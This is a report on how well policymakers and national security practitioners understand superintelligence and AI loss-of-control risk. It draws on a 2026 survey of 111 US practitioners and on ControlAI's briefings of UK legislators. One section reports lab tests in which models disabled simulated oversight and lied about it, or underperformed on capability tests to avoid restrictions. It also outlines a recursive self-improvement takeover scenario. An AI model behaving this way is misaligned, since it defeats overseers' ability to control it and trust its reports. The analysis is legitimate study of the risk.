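# What policymakers understand about superintelligence, and how far knowledge of AI risk is confined to national security agencies

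## Superintelligence, loss of control and who in government is expected to know about them

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) whose abilities significantly surpass those of humans across all domains. Nobody has built one, though many of the leading AI companies hope to. Since 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park in England for a first summit on AI safety, ministers, legislators and officials have had to form a view on whether such systems are coming and whether people could keep control of them. Few can check the answer for themselves, so they depend on what companies, scientists and government specialists tell them. One complaint is that this knowledge is confined to the national security agencies.

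Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most people place before superintelligence, is AI with roughly human-level knowledge and ability across all domains, though people disagree on the exact definition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for policymakers with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its glossary has no entry for superintelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, a machine that far outdoes people at mental work in "virtually all domains of interest". Frontier models, which already exist, are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

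Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI, for example to build weapons or attack computer networks. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Security agencies have long dealt with hostile people, so misuse is a familiar kind of problem for them, while loss of control may involve no enemy. Some writers also use "loss of control" for the gradual handing over of decisions to machines, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control. Two officials can therefore agree that they fear "loss of control" when one means a system that evades its operators and the other means a civil service that can no longer make decisions without software.

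### How people could lose control

The argument starts from how developers build these systems. A frontier model is a neural network, a mass of numerical connection strengths called weights. Developers train it by running vast quantities of data through it and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes its behaviour by hand, as an engineer does with an ordinary program, and researchers often cannot trace why a particular input leads to a particular output. Developers can therefore reward the wrong thing without noticing. Brookings gives the example of a system that was rewarded for points in a computer racing game and went round in circles collecting them instead of racing to the finish. A system can also learn the wrong behaviour when the reward is right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the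 agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Both are examples of misalignment, a tendency of an AI system to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended.

A far more capable AI system could conceal its actions and resist shutdown even if its goal were harmless, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would lead to loss of control only if three conditions were met together: the system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and its deployment gives it the opportunity, for example through access to cloud computing or a power grid. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory tests. After an instruction to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests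 when the prompt said that high scores would bring restrictions. The settings were contrived, and the models mostly failed in basic ways or were caught. Still, governments that rely on tests to warn them of danger have reason to worry about models that underperform in those tests.

The remaining ingredient is long work without supervision, above all on AI research itself. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US government's readiness, describes how this could happen. A company uses one model to speed up its research two- or threefold, and the next model speeds it up tenfold. The safety staff ask for a pause, but the leadership refuses because a less careful rival might get there first. Fewer and fewer researchers understand the experiments, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security measures, and after some days or months nobody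 at the company can stop the process. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems building better AI systems without human involvement. The computer scientist I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965, and arguments that AGI would lead to superintelligence usually rely on it. Wasil and colleagues call the takeover at the end of their scenario quite unlikely in its details. They also list the scenario's assumptions, including that AI can greatly accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control the goals of AI agents. Someone who rejects all of those assumptions has little reason to fear the outcome.

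Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet work alone for long enough to cause loss of control. By autumn 2026, however, frontier models were solving complex, multistep problems independently and writing their own internal code, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They had also carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, including the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, though these were not loss of control in the strict sense, which requires that people have no clear way of regaining it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months, and that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits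 Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that autumn.

### Why some experts doubt it

Many informed people think superintelligence is remote or that the whole idea is confused. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing booklet for policymakers, describes one camp that regards AI as largely hype and believes today's systems have fundamental limits that will persist. Another camp calls AI a "normal" technology. Its members expect very large effects, but they think firms, armies and bureaucracies will remain the ones who act and will absorb AI over decades, as they absorbed earlier technologies. They think it is a mistake to picture AI as a separate and highly autonomous species.

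Other objections are technical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI researchers for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The computer scientists Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that a system trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence, because it learns about words rather than the world. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that general intelligence requires sentience, which language models lack. Other experts accept that AI may become very capable but expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm.

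Some of these objections have held up better than others. The survey asked about scaling up current approaches, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon by some other method. Vallor's point may be right about minds but irrelevant to safety, since a system can attack a computer network without feeling anything. In July 2025 Brookings also argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician, and that there was therefore plenty of time. AISI's letter, which describes companies using AI to build their next models at an accelerating rate, has made that claim out of date. The argument from monitoring is harder to dismiss, but it depends on whether oversight improves as fast as capability, which nobody yet knows. Even Brookings, which thinks the danger is distant, treats alignment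 as a major unsolved problem.

### How knowledge travels from a company to the public

Employees of the company that built an AI model are the first to see its new capabilities. In an orderly process, they inform a government institute that tests frontier models, such as AISI, and the information then passes to a security agency, an adviser, a minister, the legislature and finally the public, though it can stop at any of these points.

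Companies keep much of what they know about their models confidential for commercial reasons, some of them good. This includes which data they used, what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests. They also have internal models that are more capable than anything outsiders can use. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that companies gave the testing institutes access voluntarily, and that American reporting rules at the time did not require a developer to report an alarming ability it noticed during training, outside a formal safety test. Two years later, the US government still could not verify what the frontier companies told it, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which cited a survey of security practitioners.

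An institute that gets access also needs people who can interpret what they find. AISI's American counterpart, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in earlier documents, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Money is a crude measure of expertise, but a budget that much smaller limits how many engineers an institute can hire and models it can examine.

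Governments classify findings that touch on weapons or intelligence. Under the need-to-know rule, secret information goes only to people who hold a clearance and need it for their duties. An official who plans for power cuts, or a legislator drafting an AI bill, may not qualify, even with strong practical reasons to want the findings. Some evaluators already withhold all their results on biological and chemical risks because they consider them too sensitive.

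An adviser who has the information must still persuade a busy superior that it matters. Wasil and colleagues imagine a staffer who receives a worrying report about a model and does not know whom to tell. They also imagine a staffer who reaches a senior official, but the official dismisses the report because "the model is good at AI research" does not sound like a national security emergency to anyone who has never heard the argument about recursive self-improvement. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. By the time legislators understand a briefing, they may therefore be regulating the models of two years ago. They also cannot tell voters what they learned in a secret session.

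On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, quoted AISI's letter to a parliamentary committee, and news agencies reported his words worldwide the same day. The institute had written that it believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but that it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read out this caveat, which summaries tend to omit, along with the warning.

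People also skip steps. Burnham had spoken two days earlier to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI developers. Whistleblowers can go straight to officials or the press. These shortcuts are fast, but a prime minister who calls a chief executive is hearing from an interested party and cannot check the answer unless someone in government has tested the model.

### Awareness, comprehension and capacity to act

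An official can "know about" superintelligence in three different senses. Awareness is the lowest level and means having heard of the risk. Comprehension means being able to explain how the risk would arise, and capacity to act means having the authority and a procedure to respond.

By late 2026, anyone who followed the news was aware of AI risk, but understanding it takes more. A minister who can say only that AI "might get out of hand" is aware of the risk without understanding it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests questions that officials should ask anyone who proposes an AI policy, and the same questions would be a fair test of the officials' own understanding. Is the actor a human, a human with an AI system, or the system alone? Is the concern an accident, misuse or loss of control? What evidence would change your mind, and will it come before the chance to act has gone?

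Burnham holds his country's highest office and is aware of the risk, but he still lacks the capacity to act on it. He repeated the institute's reasoning to legislators and proposed an agreement among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, at a summit in November 2027, though he conceded that the world could not wait that long. He also announced a government committee on AI, according to Report's *Бернем* (2026), a summary of Sky News coverage. The committee falls well short of a procedure for responding when a company reports that it cannot shut down a model.

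Washington's limits are partly legal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026, although according to Hashim and colleagues one would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing practice of approving releases. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Capacity also depends on routine administration, such as whether AI appears in a government's risk register, a list of possible emergencies that usually gives the estimated likelihood and impact of each and the department responsible. Wasil and colleagues found in 2024 that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

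### Two claims about the silo

Siloing means confining knowledge to one part of government, so that others who need it do not get it. The complaint that knowledge of AI risk is siloed mixes two claims that need different remedies.

According to one claim, national security specialists know about superintelligence and loss of control, but politicians do not. These specialists work in a state's defence, intelligence, diplomatic and internal security bodies, or are advisers and researchers who work closely with them. If the claim is right, governments should share what the specialists know through more briefings, more security clearances and wider circulation of assessments. A rival claim is that nobody in government knows enough, including the specialists. In that case, more briefings would mostly spread the specialists' own uncertainty, and governments would do better to put the effort into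 testing models independently and hiring people who can do it.

A researcher could tell the claims apart by putting the same questions to specialists and politicians. If the specialists understand the risk, they should be able to explain how it would arise, and their explanations should resemble one another more than the politicians' do. Agreement alone proves little, since a profession can share a mistake, so the researcher could also test whether the specialists can verify a company's statement about its model without the company's help. When secret assessments are eventually released, they can be checked for anything the open literature lacked. Researchers could also follow politicians after a briefing. If the politicians begin to act, ignorance was holding them back, but if they are well informed and still have nobody to call, the problem was a lack of capacity.

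Government officials may know more about one kind of AI risk than another, such as misuse compared with loss of control. In hypothetical scenarios by Wasil and colleagues, national security officials have had several briefings on AI and biological weapons and take the threat seriously, but they rank an explosion in AI capabilities below China and other concerns. A government like that would be well informed about misuse and poorly informed about loss of control, and asking its officials a single question about "AI risk" would not reveal the difference.

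Hard evidence is scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology started its *AI Risk Barometer*, an American survey project, because it saw little empirical research on how national security actors perceive and prepare for AGI and superintelligence. The evidence so far tends to suggest that nobody knows enough. AISI has better access to frontier models than almost any other public body, yet it says it is highly uncertain about how they will develop. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked American practitioners about the matter for *AI and the Future of National Security*, and the specialists disagreed on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

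## What 111 American national security practitioners said in 2026

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 current and former American national security practitioners more than 70 questions, on topics ranging from nuclear command to the year superintelligence might arrive. People in these jobs seldom answer such questions in public. Bridget Williams, a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions, said at the launch that her institute had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

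### Who answered

Of the 111 practitioners, 87% were serving or had served in the US government. Their median service was ten years, and nearly a quarter had served for 20 or more. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the White House and its offices, 21% in the intelligence agencies and 17% in or for Congress. The group included retired generals and former under secretaries.

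However, these respondents should understand AI better than typical security officials do. Some 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their jobs. More than half named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, while 16% named intelligence.

The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). It offered $150 to everyone who completed the survey. Sixteen people answered in an interview instead of online, which may have made them give more respectable answers. The researchers acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue are probably overrepresented. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Philip Reiner, the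 institute's chief executive, wrote that they had chosen the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. But sample size cannot prevent bias that comes from recruitment. If people worried about AI are more likely to be invited and to accept, a thousand respondents recruited the same way would be just as skewed.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. When the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Security and Technology began the project, they listed a catastrophic loss of control among its subjects (*IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project*, 2025). A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect the choice of questions and of findings to publicise than to distort the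 tallies, so the publicity deserves a closer check than the data.

The institute collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and just before the Hugging Face breach became public. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure the summer's incidents would have influenced the results.

### When they expect superintelligence

The median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, and the typical gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years. Twenty respondents said that superintelligence would never follow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say whether the 2038 median includes those twenty or covers only respondents who think superintelligence will happen.

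The questionnaire asked for the years by which the respondent saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, so the years should not get earlier as the probability rises. Seventeen people gave years in an order that made no sense, and two more gave them exactly backwards. The analysts reordered the two reversed forecasts and kept only the middle year from the other seventeen. Perhaps these respondents were in a hurry, or were not used to forecasting in this form. Either way, 2032 is better read as "probably within a decade" than as a considered date.

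### Losing control without a catastrophe

| Event | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median probability 33%; the middle half of respondents ranged from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents gave 10% or more |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave 10% or more; 40% gave 5% or more |
| AI drives humanity extinct | Within 50 years | A majority of respondents gave less than 1% |

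A person can consistently believe both the top and bottom rows, though they look contradictory. If somebody puts loss of control at 33% and extinction at 1%, and extinction could come only through loss of control, then she thinks it would follow in about one case in 33. The figure would be lower still because her extinction estimate covers 50 years and her loss-of-control estimate covers only ten.

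That is a reasonable view if most losses of control would be small or reversible. A loss of control doesn't have to kill anyone. An AI agent that copies itself into a company's cloud account and runs there until engineers find it is outside human control. Software that decides who gets a loan or a visa is arguably also outside human control once the officials who understood the decisions have retired.

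The survey report describes the event only as "AI operates outside human control", which leaves unclear whether one system counts or it must be AI in general, whether an hour is enough, and whether people could get control back. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, describes the same scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". The institute did not print the questionnaire in its report, so readers cannot tell which version the respondents saw. On a loose reading, the breaches of July 2026 might already qualify.

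Answers clustered near both ends of the scale. This may partly reflect real disagreement about the danger, but the same pattern would appear if half the group had imagined a runaway program and the other half a permanent takeover.

The institute also misreported the number, writing in its press release that 33% of respondents expected the scenario within ten years. The 33% is the median probability respondents gave, so half put the chance at 33% or lower and half at 33% or higher. At the launch Tkeshelashvili went further and said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though half of them thought the odds were no better than one in three. Officials were among the people the survey was meant to inform, and any who read only the press release would get a false idea of what the specialists believe.

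The security practitioners do not seem unusually alarmed or calm, since experts outside the security world give similar answers about similar events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, found that the median AI expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the same panel's median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The practitioners' threshold of 10 million deaths falls between these two events in severity, and many of them chose a probability from 1% to just under 5%.

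### The 61% headline

The press release opened with the claim that a majority of national security experts see the risk of an AI catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate. The majority was 61%, a figure that comes from 56 people.

The calculation combines answers to two questions: how likely an AI-caused catastrophe was by 2050, and how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading the world in AI. Respondents chose ranges, and on the second question 35% chose the lowest, "below 1%", while 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

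Only 56 of the 111 gave a concrete answer to both questions. Of those 56, about 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, about nine (16%) put it in the same range, and the remaining 22 or so put it lower. Those who put the risk above their limit made up 23% of the full sample. Including those who put it in the same range raises the share to 31% of the full sample, or 61% of the 56.

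The share among all 111 would be 31% if the other 55 had all placed the risk below their limit, and 80% if none had. Many of those 55 declined to name a limit, so no comparison is possible for them.

The nine are also hard to classify, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the limit in two ways. In one place it is the most risk that society should accept, and in a chart caption it is the level at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. Someone whose estimate equals the limit would find the risk acceptable under the first description but not under the second.

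Shanahan and Reiner wrote in the foreword that "a majority of respondents" place the risk at or above their own threshold, but did not mention that this calculation leaves out half the sample. According to a later passage, most experts believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, which was not true even among the 56 people who answered both questions. The executive summary is more careful and applies the 61% figure only to those 56. The result is still troubling, because about 25 people with careers in national security think their country is running a higher risk of mass death than it should accept.

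### Why misuse comes first

When asked for the three greatest threats from AI to American national security, 72% of the practitioners named misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation was next, at 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and the gradual ceding of human agency to AI, the passive form of loss of control, were each named by 39%.

A panel of 272 international experts, questioned in late 2025, also put weapons and cyberattacks first, but only 26.8% of them ranked that risk in their top three, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Those experts chose from 24 risks, which spread out their votes, so the gap between 72% and 26.8% is weak evidence of who fears misuse more. Their study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within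 five years for 18 of the 24 risks if current trends continue. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so the experts were not necessarily far gloomier than the Americans.

The practitioners' priorities changed when the questions became more specific. On warfare, 62% put AI that speeds up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle among their top three concerns. Among the 42 people who answered on nuclear weapons, the leading worries were faulty AI recommendations and officers who trust a machine too much because they have no time to check it. They most feared an accidental launch. In both cases the danger comes from a country's own systems. So the practitioners do think about losing control, but mostly in a form they know from their work, where the machine is too fast for the person who is supposed to supervise it. They are less familiar with AI systems that resist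 their operators, and the general ranking may reflect that.

They agreed more about biological weapons. Of the 25 people who answered that part, 70% thought AI already made such weapons meaningfully easier to develop or would do so within two to three years. Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, said at the launch that she meets less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security specialists may know something that biologists do not, or they may share a mistaken assumption that laboratory experience would correct. Some respondents themselves made the biologists' argument that designing a pathogen matters less than being able to grow, store and spread it.

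### What practitioners wrote about their own community

One optional question asked for the most significant gap in the security community's understanding of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report "near-universal agreement" that the sector underestimates the pace of AI progress, but they publish no count. The question also assumed that a gap existed, so the detail in the answers is more useful than their apparent unanimity.

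Respondents complained most often that their colleagues assumed they had years to plan for changes that now arrive in months. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said their colleagues were only beginning conversations that AI specialists had held years earlier, and that planning had not caught up with AI agents. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, similarly says that strategists and military experts could until recently laugh at people who warned about AGI.

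Many respondents also thought the government could not judge AI for itself, because senior officials lack technical knowledge and rely on advice from companies with products to sell. One respondent feared that firms would use this reliance to shape policy for profit rather than the public interest. Some opposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a single state-led effort like the one that built the atomic bomb, because it would tie the government even more closely to a few firms. They preferred wider sharing of information between government and industry, and more public money for research into where AI fails.

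Better-informed officials would still need a way to test what they buy. Respondents described years of underinvestment in testing and a lack of reliable government benchmarks for frontier models. The military may therefore adopt a system without independently checking how it behaves. The June 2026 presidential directive on AI in national security increased the pressure to adopt by requiring the Pentagon to bring in frontier models faster.

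Respondents wrote that no framework, threshold or process exists for turning a warning sign into a decision. Even those who expected signs doubted that anyone would be ready to act on them. The group split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede human-level AI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Whether a loss of control would be visible in time is a separate question, though the foreword presents the split as a disagreement about it. An agency might see human-level AI coming a year ahead and still fail to notice that a particular system had escaped its controls.

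The institute also asked 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system had been built and deployed. The biggest gaps respondents named in defending against AI threats were speed of response (59%), legal frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and business (38%). These are problems of organisation, and more knowledge about AI would not by itself give anyone the authority to disconnect a system.

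Some respondents saw the opposite error. One thought leaders overestimate what AI can do now and soon, and underestimate how hard it is to fit language models into military equipment. Others wrote that the companies' models fail badly in real security work, or that leaders' attention to risk was holding back innovation. These complaints are compatible with the complaints about speed, because a leader can expect too much from this year's model and too little from the one that arrives in two years. Both mistakes are dangerous, since the first leads people to rely on AI too early and the second leaves them unprepared for later systems.

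### The objection to planning for superintelligence

Several respondents rejected AGI and superintelligence as a basis for policy. One argued that the government could improve its security capabilities without deciding whether either was coming. Others accused companies of distorting the definitions to attract investors. Critics elsewhere have made similar arguments. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats promises of a world-changing AGI as central to the companies' sales pitch, and an opinion article in Asia Times criticizes American AI strategy for depending on a concept that nobody can clearly define or reliably measure.

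O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, explained how the idea of superintelligence could do harm even if superintelligence never arrives. Politicians have limited time, and attention to hypothetical machines can distract them from existing problems. His example was a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so the companies promised little about products they were already bringing to market. He also feared that officials would accept very costly measures because of a forecast they could not assess, such as tightening restrictions on chip sales to China or requiring licences, which only large firms could afford, to train advanced models.

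O'Shaughnessy also worried about secrecy. If superintelligence is treated as an urgent security matter, decisions about AI move to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat. The framing itself then helps confine knowledge of AI risk to security agencies. Tech Policy Press' *What Happens When Superintelligence Doesn't Appear in a Few Months* similarly argues that appeals to national security help large AI investments get past objections that people would ordinarily debate on their merits.

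The technical part of O'Shaughnessy's case is now out of date. He wrote that people still played the central role in the most impressive examples of AI autonomy. By mid-2026, 92% of the cybersecurity respondents thought AI agents could discover software vulnerabilities on their own, and agents broke into real networks that summer. But his argument about closed forums applies whether or not superintelligence is near.

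Taking AGI seriously does not require racing to build it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage could drive states into a dangerous contest, and propose lowering the stakes by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the military benefits of AGI would be uncertain and "easy to overstate", since opponents adapt and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win a major war easily. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible, but its researchers have also set out the choices governments would face at each stage of AGI's arrival (CNAS 2026).

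Governments can justify many precautions without talking about superintelligence, because independent testing, stronger computer security and a procedure for incidents are worth having whether AI stalls or keeps improving. But some decisions hardly come up unless officials take much more capable AI seriously, such as whether a company may let AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A government could deal with these decisions without mentioning superintelligence by naming specific abilities that trigger a response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what such thresholds should be, but they do not propose any.

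### Whether the specialists understand the risk

These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that security specialists understand the risk and only politicians do not. The respondents, who know more about AI than most of their colleagues, described a national security community that is behind on the technology, cannot check what vendors say and has no procedure for an emergency. Ordinary security officials rarely work on AI and presumably know less.

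The respondents are not neutral, since AI specialists have some interest in saying that the government needs more AI specialists, and people often underestimate what their colleagues know. The published results also contain opinions rather than a test of comprehension, since nobody had to explain how a loss of control would arise. The survey has no matching group of politicians, and the published results do not separate out the respondents with experience in Congress. The survey can therefore weaken the claim about specialists, but it cannot show whether politicians understand the subject any less.

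The wide spread of probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, since AI researchers disagree about these matters too. Dependence on vendors is stronger evidence, because a specialist who cannot verify a company's claim about its model has to take the company's word for it, just as a backbench legislator does.

Shanahan and Reiner drew the more flattering conclusion that the community had more or less reached the right verdict and that its institutions had failed to act on it. That failure is plausible, given how many respondents described it. But the forecasts about loss of control and catastrophe cover at least a decade, so nobody can yet know whether the verdict is right.

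A narrower version of the claim still holds. A minority of the security community follows AI closely, expects very capable systems within about a decade and worries about losing control of them. Many in this minority think their colleagues have not caught up. If they are right, this knowledge is unevenly shared even within the security agencies, and a politician who asks a general about superintelligence may learn very little.

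## Briefing British parliamentarians one at a time

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Since late 2024, its staff have explained superintelligence to British legislators in private meetings, usually one legislator at a time, and asked them to sign a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, who trained as an economist and leads this work, has published two accounts of it. She wrote them for other campaigners, but they describe in unusual detail what a large group of politicians did and did not know about advanced AI.

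### How a meeting runs

ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for legislators who had shown an interest in AI. That was slow, so she began writing to others without an introduction, and kept writing when they did not reply. A briefing lasts 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend.

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a listener who doesn't know the speaker will ask for proof. García Martínez instead hands over the list of scientists and company heads who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk. The legislator reads the names and wonders why people who build the technology would sign it. That lets her explain how developers train AI models, which she describes as "grown, not built".

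She then presents a 2024 paper on scheming by AI models, with a video of under two minutes, as evidence about loss of control. She also cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must prove them safe before anyone uses them. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep. Before leaving, she tries to ask which colleague she should see next.

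García Martínez deliberately keeps the argument simple, because a legislator who supports a campaign has to defend it to constituents in her own words, and she will forget a technical argument even if it convinced her at the time. A simple argument is easier to pass on, but it leaves out some important points. A legislator who remembers that AI is grown can explain why engineers cannot simply delete bad behaviour, but she may not be able to say how contrived the laboratory tests were, or why some researchers doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence.

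### What surprised them and what they asked

García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met by May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. They had mostly used ChatGPT now and then for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more.

Parliamentarians were most surprised by how little control engineers have over a model's behaviour. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that they were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives people or resists shutdown, nobody programmed it to. This is basic knowledge in the field, and it matters for policy because a minister who believes that programmers write every behaviour will expect a company to remove a dangerous one as soon as the government complains.

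Other assumptions came out in conversation. One parliamentarian said that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, because that is what boards are for. Some people thought a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. A staffer dismissed ChatGPT as good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Others were defeatist and asked how a state that could not get suicide videos off the internet would manage something this powerful.

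Some parliamentarians suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replies that independent scientists give the same warnings, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This answers the suspicion about motives well, but people who sincerely believe the warnings can still be wrong about the technology.

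She found that party made little difference to the reactions she got, although she had expected Conservative and Labour politicians to differ. Reactions depended more on whether someone had studied computer science, had worked on problems such as climate change that require countries to coordinate, or had a child working in technology.

### Why they had not read about it

None of the material in these briefings was secret. Any of the legislators could have read the paper on scheming or the scientists' warnings, so the need-to-know rule cannot explain why they were surprised.

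Parliamentarians were short of time and staff. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. These teams also have to cover every other subject that comes before the legislature. Most staff told García Martínez they wanted to know more about AI but lacked the time. A neutral briefing service might help these offices, but more security clearances would not.

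In the meantime, outsiders with a stake in the result do most of the explaining. Several of the people García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI. The imbalance is greater among ministers. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, went through the official disclosures for the five quarters to the end of 2025. The pair, one of whom writes as lgonza, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting in that time. ControlAI's briefings present one side, but a legislator who refuses them may not hear a balanced account from anyone else.

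### Counting meetings and signatures

ControlAI's figures look inconsistent because some count meetings, some count people and some count signatures.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 70+ | Parliamentarians whom García Martínez had briefed; one in three signed |
| December 2025 | 100+ | Signatories |
| February 2026 | 150+ | Her meetings with parliamentarians and their teams, including follow-ups |
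| February 2026 | 140 | First briefings among those meetings; a parliamentarian attended 126 and only staff attended 14 |
| 5 May 2026 | 160+ | Meetings held by the whole group |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | Signatories: 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures |

ControlAI claims on its website to have briefed "over 150 parliamentarians", but García Martínez's own total is 126. Colleagues may have briefed the others without her, or someone may have reported the number of meetings as the number of people.

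About 42% of the people in her sample were MPs, so she had briefed between 50 and 60 of the 650, or fewer than one in ten.

The signatories are easier to check because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* names them. Excluding a duplicate, it lists 44 MPs (6.8% of the House of Commons), 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The total of 120 is slightly below the 125 the group reported in May.

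lgonza and the co-author put the share across all the legislatures at 8.9%, but the true share was about 7%. Their figure would require a total of about 1,400 legislators, which is too few. The Commons has 650 members, the Scottish Parliament has 129, the Northern Ireland Assembly has 90, and the Welsh Senedd had 60 until its enlargement in May 2026. That would leave fewer than 500 for the House of Lords, which has roughly 800. Scotland and Wales also held elections two days after the May count, so some of the 32 devolved signatories may no longer hold a seat.

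ControlAI gained about 100 signatures in its first 13 months, or nearly eight a month, but only about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. In an article in summer 2026, Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, still put the number at "over 125". When García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", she may have had in mind public statements by legislators, which did become more frequent.

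### What a signature proves

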